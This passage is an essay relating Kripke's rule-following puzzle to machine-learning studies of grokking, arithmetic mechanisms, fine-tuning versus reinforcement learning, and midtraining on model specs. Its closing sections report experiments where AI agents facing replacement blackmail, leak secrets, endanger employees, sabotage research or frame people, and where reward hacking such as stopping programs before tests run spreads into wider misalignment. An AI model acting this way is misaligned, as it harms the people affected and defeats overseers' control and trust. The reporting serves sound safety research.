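She might reply that she learned a general method: count out 68 marbles, count out 57 more, push the heaps together and count them all. But the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant "quount", which matches counting only for small heaps, and he can reinterpret any explanation of "count" in the same way. Stating a rule doesn't answer him, because the learner has also used the words in it only a finite number of times.

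The philosopher David Lewis accepted the obvious answer, that addition is the more natural thing to have meant because adding goes on in the same way when the numbers get big and quadding does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) objects that people know what they mean by "plus" without comparing hypotheses for naturalness. This objection has less force if the aim is only to predict what a learner will do. Pupils may say 125 because they find plus easier to learn than quus, but the explanation would then lie in the pupils rather than in the answers their teachers had praised.

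### What the pupil would have said

Another reply is that the pupil was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. A glass is fragile even if nobody has dropped it, and she may likewise have had the disposition before any question triggered it. On this account, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer with the sum.

Kripke objected that a person's dispositions to add are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can define a function that agrees with addition for every pair she could manage and gives 5 for the rest. Her dispositions fit that function as well as they fit addition.

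She is also disposed to make errors. Suppose she always forgets to carry, and says that 19 + 19 is 28. Most people would say she means addition and gets it wrong. But if she means whatever function her answers follow, 28 is correct for that function, and she can never make a systematic mistake. Kripke thought almost all the objections came down to the difference between what she is disposed to say and what she should say if she means addition.

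Simon Blackburn defended the appeal to dispositions by pointing out that even a glass has infinitely many. It would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, he argued, the pupil's answer to an enormous sum is the one she would reach by repeating the procedures she already uses. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be an ordinary glass, but the pupil might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say she has that ability now.

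To deal with errors, Jared Warren counts only what the pupil would say in normal conditions, when she is clear-headed. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a clear-headed person might still mean some other function and keep getting it wrong. Ruling that out seems to require saying that she means addition, which the account was supposed to explain. Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections work only against theories that tie a word's meaning to a single disposition. If all her dispositions count, the pupil who says 28 might still mean addition, for instance because she would correct herself after counting marbles. This seems promising for errors, but it doesn't obviously help with numbers too long for her to read.

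### Agreement with other people

In his own answer, which he offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the pupil alone. Other people may say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and if her mistakes are not bizarre. A teacher would see 28 as a slip in a familiar procedure, but a pupil who said that 68 + 57 was 5 might not seem to be adding at all. Judging people this way is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as he does.

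A community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask why its practice counts as addition. Kripke answers by describing when people accept that someone means addition, without naming a fact that would make this true of them. Boghossian and others doubt that this answer is stable, because a norm about when to say "she means addition" must also have a definite content.

*Asymmetric Communication*, a 2026 paper on language models, applies the community answer to machines. It holds that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate and correct what one does. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), Barman, Naim and Asher similarly contrast a speaker, whom other people continually correct, with a model taking a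 test, which is checked only against a fixed record of past judgements. The contrast is less sharp during training, when a network may receive millions of corrections.

### A network that generalised late

Kripke also rejected the idea that a person means addition because she is, in effect, a machine that embodies it. When the machine is a neural network, researchers can at least look inside it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a small transformer that had learned modular addition. This is how hours add on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because the count starts again after twelve. The transformer used 113 instead of twelve, so 68 + 57 came to 12.

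The numbers from 0 to 112 make 12,769 ordered pairs. The researchers trained the network on the correct answers to 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. Each of the roughly 8,900 remaining pairs could have any of 113 answers, so the number of functions that fit the training pairs was 113 to the power of about 8,900.

The network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, but it still failed on the others. Its accuracy on the untrained pairs improved little over thousands more passes, then rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000. Researchers call such delays grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported them in 2022.

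By that time the network's answers to the training pairs left almost nothing to correct. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change largely to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's parameters during training. A method that works for every pair can run on smaller parameters than a store of memorised answers, so weight decay gradually moves the network towards the method. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not generalise. The same examples can produce a network that has memorised sums or one that can add, depending on how researchers train it.

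*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that only two families of mechanism matter in this task, one that memorises and one that generalises. If that is right, almost none of the functions that fit the examples were ever serious candidates, much as Lewis thought that quus was not one.

### How the network adds

The network first turns each number into an angle. On an ordinary clock each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. In the network, the angle for a number *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2πk/113 and *k* is the whole number of times the numbers go round the circle. The network's embeddings contain the cosine and sine of each angle.

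Its middle layers then combine the two numbers in accordance with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 9 + 5 on the ordinary clock, the cosine and sine of 270 degrees are 0 and −1, and those of 150 degrees are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give

cosine: 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sine: (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

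These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is the position of two o'clock.

To read off the answer, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is at the same point on the circle as *a* + *b*. But one o'clock and three o'clock both score 0.87, which is close to 1, so the network runs the same calculation with several values of *k* and adds up the scores. The table shows this for 9 + 5 with two values of *k*. When *k* is 5, each hour takes up 150 degrees, so neighbouring hours end up far apart.

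| Possible answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 o'clock | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 o'clock | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 2 o'clock | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 o'clock | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 o'clock | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 o'clock | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The right answer now leads its nearest rivals by 1.00 instead of 0.13. The real network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

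Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Removing any one of the five values from its output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network with values calculated from trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

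Similar measurements during training showed that the mechanism grew steadily from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while the network was still failing on untrained pairs. Anyone relying on probes alone would have thought the network was learning nothing useful.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found both the delay and the trigonometric method in a model that generates images. But networks do not always learn arithmetic this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same sums. Researchers can also miss a method if they use the wrong tools. Networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to have no tidy method until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them with a mathematical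 transform suited to multiplication and found that they use logarithms to convert multiplication into addition.

### A general method or many partial ones?

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else, so their mechanisms for it are harder to isolate. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums. When a model works out 226 − 68, for example, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to different patterns in the numbers. Each adds a little support for certain answers, and together they favour 158.

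To test whether these neurons cause the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that matched the type fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. For each problem, they then switched off only neurons whose heuristics should apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, removing arithmetic neurons left many other abilities comparatively intact.

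In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three models of similar size and found a method closer to the clock. The models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix, which rises with the size of the number and turns with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period of 10, for instance, tracks the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

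Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values into a model while it works on a different problem and see whether its answer changes. They copied in values calculated from a fitted helix instead of the model's own values for a number. In GPT-J, the calculated values did about 86% as much to restore the right answer as the model's own values. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the helix. The evidence that it adds by the clock method is weaker, because they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods the model uses.

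The strongest evidence for a shared method comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month is six months after August. The model seems to add 8 and 6 to get 14 and then convert 14 into February, rather than going round a circle of twelve months. When the researchers copied internal values from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied values from the month question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

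Researchers traced much of the adding to 28 neurons in one layer that are also used for weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons of the same kind in that layer cut it only to 86%.

The two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism. One of the 28 neurons responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. On its own, it is a heuristic of the kind that Nikankin and colleagues describe. But it works alongside neurons that track the sum in cycles of 5, 10, 20 and so on, and together they pick out one number. When the researchers switched off the two neurons for odd and even sums, the model shifted towards neighbouring answers, as one would expect if each cycle helps narrow down the answer. Some disagreement remains, because Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division,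 and found that nearly half of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

### Longer numbers

All three studies used small numbers. Barman and colleagues trained models on sums up to a certain length and then gave them slightly longer ones. The accuracy of one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell abruptly on the longer sums.

| Training method | Up to 20 digits (trained) | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
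| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Added features for the size and digits of numbers | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Added markers for the position of each digit | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Better internal features did not guarantee a general method. With the added features, the researchers could read the last digit of the sum from the internal state of another model, Llama-3.2-1B, 85% of the time, compared with 13% without them. The model still got almost none of the longest sums right.

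Such collapses do not by themselves show that the models failed to learn the rule. Barman and colleagues take them as evidence that the models did fail, because they expect a learner that knew the rule to decline gradually. But a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display also fails abruptly, and we don't conclude that it was computing quus. The researchers acknowledge that longer numbers test a model's ability to represent them as well as its ability to add.

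In another experiment, they gave models an explicit procedure for adding column by column and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90, so its right answers were poor evidence that it had followed the stated rule. These models are small or old by late 2026, so the scores don't show much about what the best current models can do.

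### What inspection can settle

Inspecting a network's internals gives researchers much more evidence than the sceptic allowed the pupil's teacher. A network that computed quus would need something inside it that responds differently once a number reaches 57, and researchers could look for it. Two networks might differ in this way even if they agreed on all sums of numbers below 57. For modular addition, there are so few pairs that researchers can also check every answer, which rules out a quus-like function that departs from addition only on untested pairs.

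Addition applies to infinitely many pairs of numbers, so researchers cannot check a system's answer for every pair. If they understand the mechanism that produces the answers, they can predict how it will handle numbers that nobody has tried, and perhaps where it will break down. It will break down somewhere, and they must then decide whether its answers beyond that point are mistakes.

Feucht and colleagues' model shows how far inspection can help with that decision. When asked which month is twenty months after October, the model gives the wrong answer. When the researchers copied its internal values from such failed questions into ordinary sums, it gave the correct total (30 for this question) 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. This locates the fault much more precisely than the pupil's answer of 28 could. But it counts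 as a fault only because the correct answer is June, which the researchers know from the calendar.

The same is true of the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. Its answer to 68 + 57 is 12, which is correct for modular addition but wrong for ordinary addition. Its parameters would be identical whichever kind of addition it was meant to perform. In the experiment, 12 is the right answer because the researchers were teaching modular addition.

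## A card game whose rule changes after training

The network that learned modular addition learned the rule from answers alone, but a language model is usually told the rule in its prompt, where people can change it after training. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a card game to test whether a trained model's answers would change when the rule in the prompt did.

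The game deals four playing cards, and the model has to write a formula that uses each card's value once and comes to 24. An ace counts as 1. During training, the prompt said that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test, it said that they count as 11, 12 and 13. One of the hands in Chu and colleagues' example prompts, an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, has a solution under both rules. When the king counts as 10,

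(10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24.

When it counts as 13, that formula comes to 33, but another one works:

(6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24.

If a model has learned in training only that a king counts as 10, it will keep producing formulas like the first one, whatever value the prompt assigns to kings.

### One rule, two kinds of training

Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters, until it could answer in the right format. They then trained it further with either more supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions or reinforcement learning, using about the same amount of computation for each. In reinforcement learning, a program checked the model's own formulas and gave 5 points for a correct one. The model lost 1 point for a legal formula with the wrong total, 2 for using a number that was not on the cards and 3 for anything else illegal. After a mistake, it received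 an error message and could try again, up to five attempts in total.

They also trained the model to follow written directions through the streets of New York. During training it chose turns from compass directions such as "northwest", but in the test it chose from "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". Both tasks had a version in words and a version with pictures.

| Task under the changed rule | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
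| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card game, words | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

(The card scores are the share of hands solved, and the navigation scores are the share of single steps that were right.)

The navigation result is more striking because the model could already use "left" and "right" quite well, and supervised fine-tuning almost wiped out this ability. In one failure that Chu and colleagues print, the route included the instruction "Turn right to face northwest", and the model answered "northwest", although the prompt allowed only the four relative directions. The instruction contained the answer for both rules, and in training the compass word had always been the right one to copy.

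The card game is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model to follow rules. The model gained only 3.5 percentage points and still failed on 85% of hands. The test also changed the arithmetic along with the rule, because counting a king as 13 requires calculating with numbers above 10, which never came up in training. A model that got better at arithmetic could gain a few points without following the rule any better. The paper's example prompts are also inconsistent, with the new values in the task description but face cards still counted as 10 in the output format. This may be a mistake only in the printed examples.

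Reinforcement learning failed completely without the first round of fine-tuning, because the model produced long, rambling answers that the program could not score. It also did not help a model that, after too much supervised fine-tuning, got less than 1% of the navigation steps right under the changed rule.

Chu and colleagues considered whether performance under the changed rule got worse because the fine-tuning examples showed only perfect solutions. They tried examples that included mistakes and the checker's messages, but performance still got worse. They concluded that the problem came from supervised fine-tuning itself, not the data.

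### The sentence that never changed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, do blame the data, but a different feature of it. Every fine-tuning example had the same sentence about face cards, so a model could match every training answer while ignoring that sentence, just as an agent in CoinRun could earn every reward while ignoring the coin.

Training a model to treat a king as 10 under the old rule also makes it more likely to treat a king as 10 when the prompt states the new rule, because the same parameters produce every answer. The two prompts differ by only a few words, so this effect is probably large unless the model's answer already depends heavily on those words.

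To test their explanation, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" version of the game, in which the prompt stated a new rule but the program marked answers by the old one. A model that ignored the new rule should do as well here as it had in training. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on answers alone, solved 71% of hands under the trained rule and none when face cards counted as 5. It solved 68% in the fake version, so it was still playing competently by the old rule. Qwen2.5-7B fit the explanation less well, solving 23% of hands when face cards counted as 5 and only 1% in the fake version.

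Lin and colleagues then tried two changes to the fine-tuning examples. They varied the rule, so that face cards might all count as 8 in one example and as 7, 8 and 9 in another, and the prompt stated the values each time. They also tried adding worked reasoning before the answer. The table gives the share of hands each model solved, with Qwen first and Llama second.

| Training | Face cards count as 10 | As 5 | As 11, 12 and 13 |
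| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, answers only | 61%, 71% | 23%, 0% | 6%, 0% |
| Fine-tuning, varied rules | 78%, 82% | 71%, 64% | 7%, 6% |
| Fine-tuning, worked reasoning | 95%, 96% | 90%, 91% | 86%, 86% |
| Fine-tuning, both | 96%, 97% | 93%, 93% | 89%, 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93%, 92% | 80%, 87% | 80%, 76% |

Varying the rule was enough to make both models use a new value when the value was small. It barely helped with 11, 12 and 13, which also required unfamiliar arithmetic. Chu and colleagues' test combined the new rule with unfamiliar arithmetic, and either could lower a model's score, so a low score is poor evidence that the model ignored the rule.

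Worked reasoning nearly solved both problems in the card game, perhaps because the model had to write out what each card was worth before calculating. It did less well in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Lin and colleagues trained models with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" and then renamed them. When the new names were arbitrary symbols, models trained on worked reasoning alone solved only 22% and 21% of puzzles. A model can reason correctly about where to push a box and still give the move its old name. When the training examples also used randomly chosen words for the moves, the scores rose to 100% and 99%.

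These results show that supervised fine-tuning can produce models that follow a changed rule. They are weaker evidence about how it compares with reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned models were learning to imitate a model trained by the other method. For each method, Lin and colleagues also reported the version of the model with the best average score across the tests, including those with changed rules. Someone who doesn't know how the rule will change can't choose a version that way.

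### What gets lost in training

The choice of version matters because accuracy under a changed rule can rise and then fall during fine-tuning. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tested the 11-billion-parameter model at many checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The model had learned the answer format by about checkpoint 50, and its accuracy with the new card values peaked at about checkpoint 140. After that, its accuracy kept improving under the trained rule but declined under the changed one. Ordinary checks for overfitting would not have shown this decline, because they use new hands played by the old rule.

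Reinforcement learning restored some of the lost accuracy, but it rarely took the model above its earlier peak. It helped only when it started from a checkpoint between about 420 and 1,200. Jin and colleagues think this is because the model needs a mixture of successes and failures. If nearly all its answers earn the same reward, it gets little information about which are better. Chu and colleagues had compared the two methods from a single late checkpoint, when much of the loss in accuracy had already happened.

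Supervised fine-tuning may do this damage partly because a hand often has several solutions. The ace, 3, 6 and king can also make 24 as (10 × 3) − (6 × 1). If the training example divides by the ace, supervised fine-tuning makes the equally correct version that multiplies by it less likely. Under reinforcement learning, both versions earn 5 points. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes a similar argument with a much simpler mathematical model. Even if every example is correct, fitting the style of the examples can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers that the model had already learned.

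*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons of the two methods measure whether training damages old abilities, not whether it creates new ones. That seems right about the navigation task, where the model started at 80.8%. It also helps explain a puzzle in the original experiment, which is that reinforcement learning had no obvious way to teach the model to read the rule. The rule was fixed during reinforcement learning too, so a formula earned 5 points whether or not the model had used the sentence about face cards. Reinforcement learning more likely left intact an ability the model already had.

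Varying the rule changes what earns the reward. If a king is worth 8 in one example and 10 in the next, no fixed value will do, and the model can be right consistently only if its answers depend on what the prompt says. This is true whether the training consists of matching examples or earning points. Much of the dispute over which method generalises better is really about training in which reading the rule made no difference to success. (The pigeons that trained on only eight pictures were in a similar position, since they could earn their grain without comparing the pictures.)

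The amount of data matters as well. A model produces many answers during reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning often uses far fewer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that fine-tuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning when they matched the total number of sampled answers. It did better still when the examples also came from a careful mixture of sources. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, likewise suggests that poor results may come more from unfavourable training conditions than from an inherent limit of the method.

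### Games in which the winner loses

In the card game, most of what a model learns under one rule is still useful under the other, because it has to do arithmetic either way. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, tested a more drastic rule change. Models saw pictures of finished board games and had to say who had won or lost. In noughts and crosses, a player who gets three in a row wins under the normal rule but loses under the inverted one. The other games were Connect Four, Reversi and Dots and Boxes, with their winning conditions reversed in the same way.

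Before any extra training, 14 models averaged 67.1% accuracy under the normal rules and 52.5% under the inverted ones, where guessing gives 50%. The boards were identical, so the difference can't come from how well the models read them. Much of the difference seems to come from the word "winner". When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with made-up words such as "KAP" and "POM", accuracy under the inverted rules rose to 63.1%, close to the 65.4% under the normal ones. When Alam added to the prompt that KAP meant a favourable outcome, accuracy under the inverted rules fell back to 53.5%.

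Stronger models had less trouble, at least when they could reason before answering. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 99% or higher in every game under both rules. When it had to answer directly, it averaged 88.0% under the normal rules and 76.4% under the inverted ones.

Alam then trained two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, by each method. Training on the normal rules made them better at new boards under those rules but worse than the untrained models under the inverted rules. Training on the inverted rules had the opposite effect. Performance under the other rule fell less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, but in Chu and colleagues' tests reinforcement learning had improved it. The difference makes sense because in these games the right answer under one rule is always wrong under the other. A model that learned one rule perfectly and ignored the prompt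 would score 100% under that rule and 0% under its opposite.

In a third arrangement, the models trained on both rules, but only in noughts and crosses and Reversi. Both methods then improved performance in Connect Four and Dots and Boxes under both rules. All three training sets contained 8,192 examples, so the improvement did not come from extra data. With both rules in the training set, the same board could require either answer, and the model had to use the rule to choose between them. The new games were similar to the training games, though. Connect Four, like noughts and crosses, is about making a line, and Dots and Boxes, like Reversi, is about finishing with more boxes or pieces than the other player. The result shows that the models could carry a reversal over to a similar game, but not that they could follow any rule they were given.

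### From mathematics to other subjects

Researchers also ask whether training on one subject helps with others, which is a different kind of generalisation from following a changed rule. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained models on the same mathematics problems with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, then tested them on general questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on a test of common sense before this training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 20.1% to 50.5% with reinforcement learning and stayed at about 20% with supervised fine-tuning.

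Shi and colleagues looked for changes inside the models with a sparse crosscoder, which describes the internal activity of several models using one shared list of features. Supervised fine-tuning quickly created many features specific to the fine-tuned model, and most of these then stayed in place. Reinforcement learning made fewer and milder changes, and these kept shifting for most of the training. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning preserves more of what a model could already do.

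Shi and colleagues also looked for features that caused the better performance. They took general questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained one got right, and kept the features that were much more active in the trained model on all five tests. They found 50 such features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Switching them off made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of these questions, depending on the test. Amplifying them made the original models answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly.

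The features clearly affect the answers, but these results don't establish that they control generalisation. The questions were chosen so that the trained model started with all of them right and the original model with all of them wrong, so any disturbance that changed some answers could only lower the trained model's score and raise the original's. With four options, a model that switched at random from a wrong answer to another option would be right a third of the time, and several of the gains are no larger than that. The smaller model's original score of 20.1% is also about what guessing would produce on a test with five options, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to answer questions in the expected form.

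In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer. They compared 18 publicly available models trained by reinforcement learning with the same models before that training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.19 points in others. But six of the 18 improved outside their training subjects, one of them by 24 points, while three got worse by more than 20.

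These models differed in many other ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Overall, none improved significantly outside its own area. Training on mathematics did help with programming, but not with questions about law, finance and medicine. As training on mathematics continued, the gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere widened, then levelled off.

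Hu and colleagues did not include supervised fine-tuning in this comparison, so it might have done even more damage. Their results still count against the broad claim that reinforcement learning generalises. Part of the disagreement with Shi and colleagues may come from the starting models. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been trained to answer questions and could learn this from training on any subject. The models in Hu and colleagues' experiments could already follow instructions, so they had less of this general skill to learn.

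## Identical training examples with different stated rules

In the card game, researchers changed the rule after training the model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) instead gave two copies of a model different rules, then trained both on identical examples.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

The examples were conversations in which an AI assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they care about affordability, favour American products, or just like cream cheese. The conversations fitted all three explanations, much as the rewards in CoinRun fitted two.

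Li and colleagues supplied the explanation separately from the conversations. They used two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a language model that had trained on general text but not yet on conversations. One copy trained on documents that attributed the assistant's cheese preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to support for America. Researchers call this stage midtraining because it comes between a model's first training on text and its fine-tuning. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on the cheese conversations.

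The tests covered topics other than cheese. The copy with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper and more accessible items in art, transport and fashion. The copy with the pro-America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both copies were trained on the same cheese conversations, so those conversations can't explain the difference.

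The documents alone might have produced the intended values. The pro-America collection, published as *Model Spec Midtraining*, contains 6,400 documents, 1,400 of them under the heading "Core Nationalistic Philosophy". Li and colleagues therefore tested models trained on the documents and on general instructions but not on the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values less strongly, so the conversations had contributed to the effect.

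Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used a stricter test on six models. They asked whether documents and conversations together do more than the sum of their separate effects. If T is how strongly a model shows a value,

interaction = T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose T is 0.50 without the documents or the conversations, 0.60 with only the documents and 0.55 with only the conversations. If the two effects added, T would be 0.65 with both, so if it is 0.75, the interaction is 0.10.

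| Model | Affordability | America |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084 | 0.062 |

Six of the twelve interactions were clearly above zero, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama, the kind of model used in the original experiment, showed the effect for America but not for affordability. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the materials and trained each version only once, while Li and colleagues averaged over four training runs. Still, the effect seems to depend a good deal on the model and the value.

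### An agent that is about to be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested whether documents could make AI agents less likely to do harm. In the tests, the model handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only single questions with answers that followed a Model Spec, and no situations like this one. The documents discussed the same spec, including why fear of being shut down can distort judgement.

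| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful behaviour | Qwen3-32B, harmful behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither documents nor these conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, they got similar results for Qwen2.5 (67%, 48% and 3%). For Qwen3 they measured 51%, 14% and 11%, so the documents explain little of the drop. Li and colleagues also found that Qwen3 could get close to zero without documents if it was trained on enough conversations with written reasoning. The documents may therefore help most when examples are scarce or the model learns less from them.

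The documents also don't make a model immune to bad examples. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the conversations with ones that broke the spec, harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them.

Li and colleagues tested what the documents should contain by writing three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and a third, as long as the second, added more detailed rules. Both longer specs reduced harmful behaviour. Models sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify doing harm, and giving reasons reduced this more than adding rules did. Qwen2.5 did it in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the reasons. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This is some evidence that reasons help a model apply a rule to a new case, though extra detail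 helped too.

### Refusals with and without reasons

Developers can also put the reasons into the examples themselves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so in 22% of trials on average.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant never took the harmful option, but this reduced the rate of harmful choices only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and act openly and within the rules, and removed the instruction before training. In these transcripts, the assistant still declined to do harm and was more likely to discuss its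 ethics and values. Training on the best set of them reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every set had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

The reasons may not explain the whole effect either, because the extra instruction could also have changed what the assistant did in the transcripts, for instance by making it more likely to raise its concerns with people. Stronger evidence comes from a set of conversations in which the assistant advised users who faced an ethical dilemma. These conversations didn't show the assistant itself refusing to commit blackmail or sabotage, yet training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of them worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the earlier transcripts. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each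 answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing Claude's intended character and values, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Together these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one test, and the benefits of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) had compared a model trained on fictional cases of AIs behaving well with one trained on cases of AIs behaving badly. After further training in reasoning, however, the two behaved much alike in most realistic tests. OpenAI's documents described other AIs in particular situations, whereas Anthropic's also described the character Claude was supposed to have. The later training differed too, since OpenAI's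 included no safety training.

### Permission to cheat

Changing the stated rule can also limit what a model learns from bad examples. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that requests or permits an unwanted behaviour, and leave it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

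A more serious problem is reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. For example, a programming model might end a program before the tests can run, so that no test fails. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported the main experiment on this problem in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that allowed such cheating. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to wider misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

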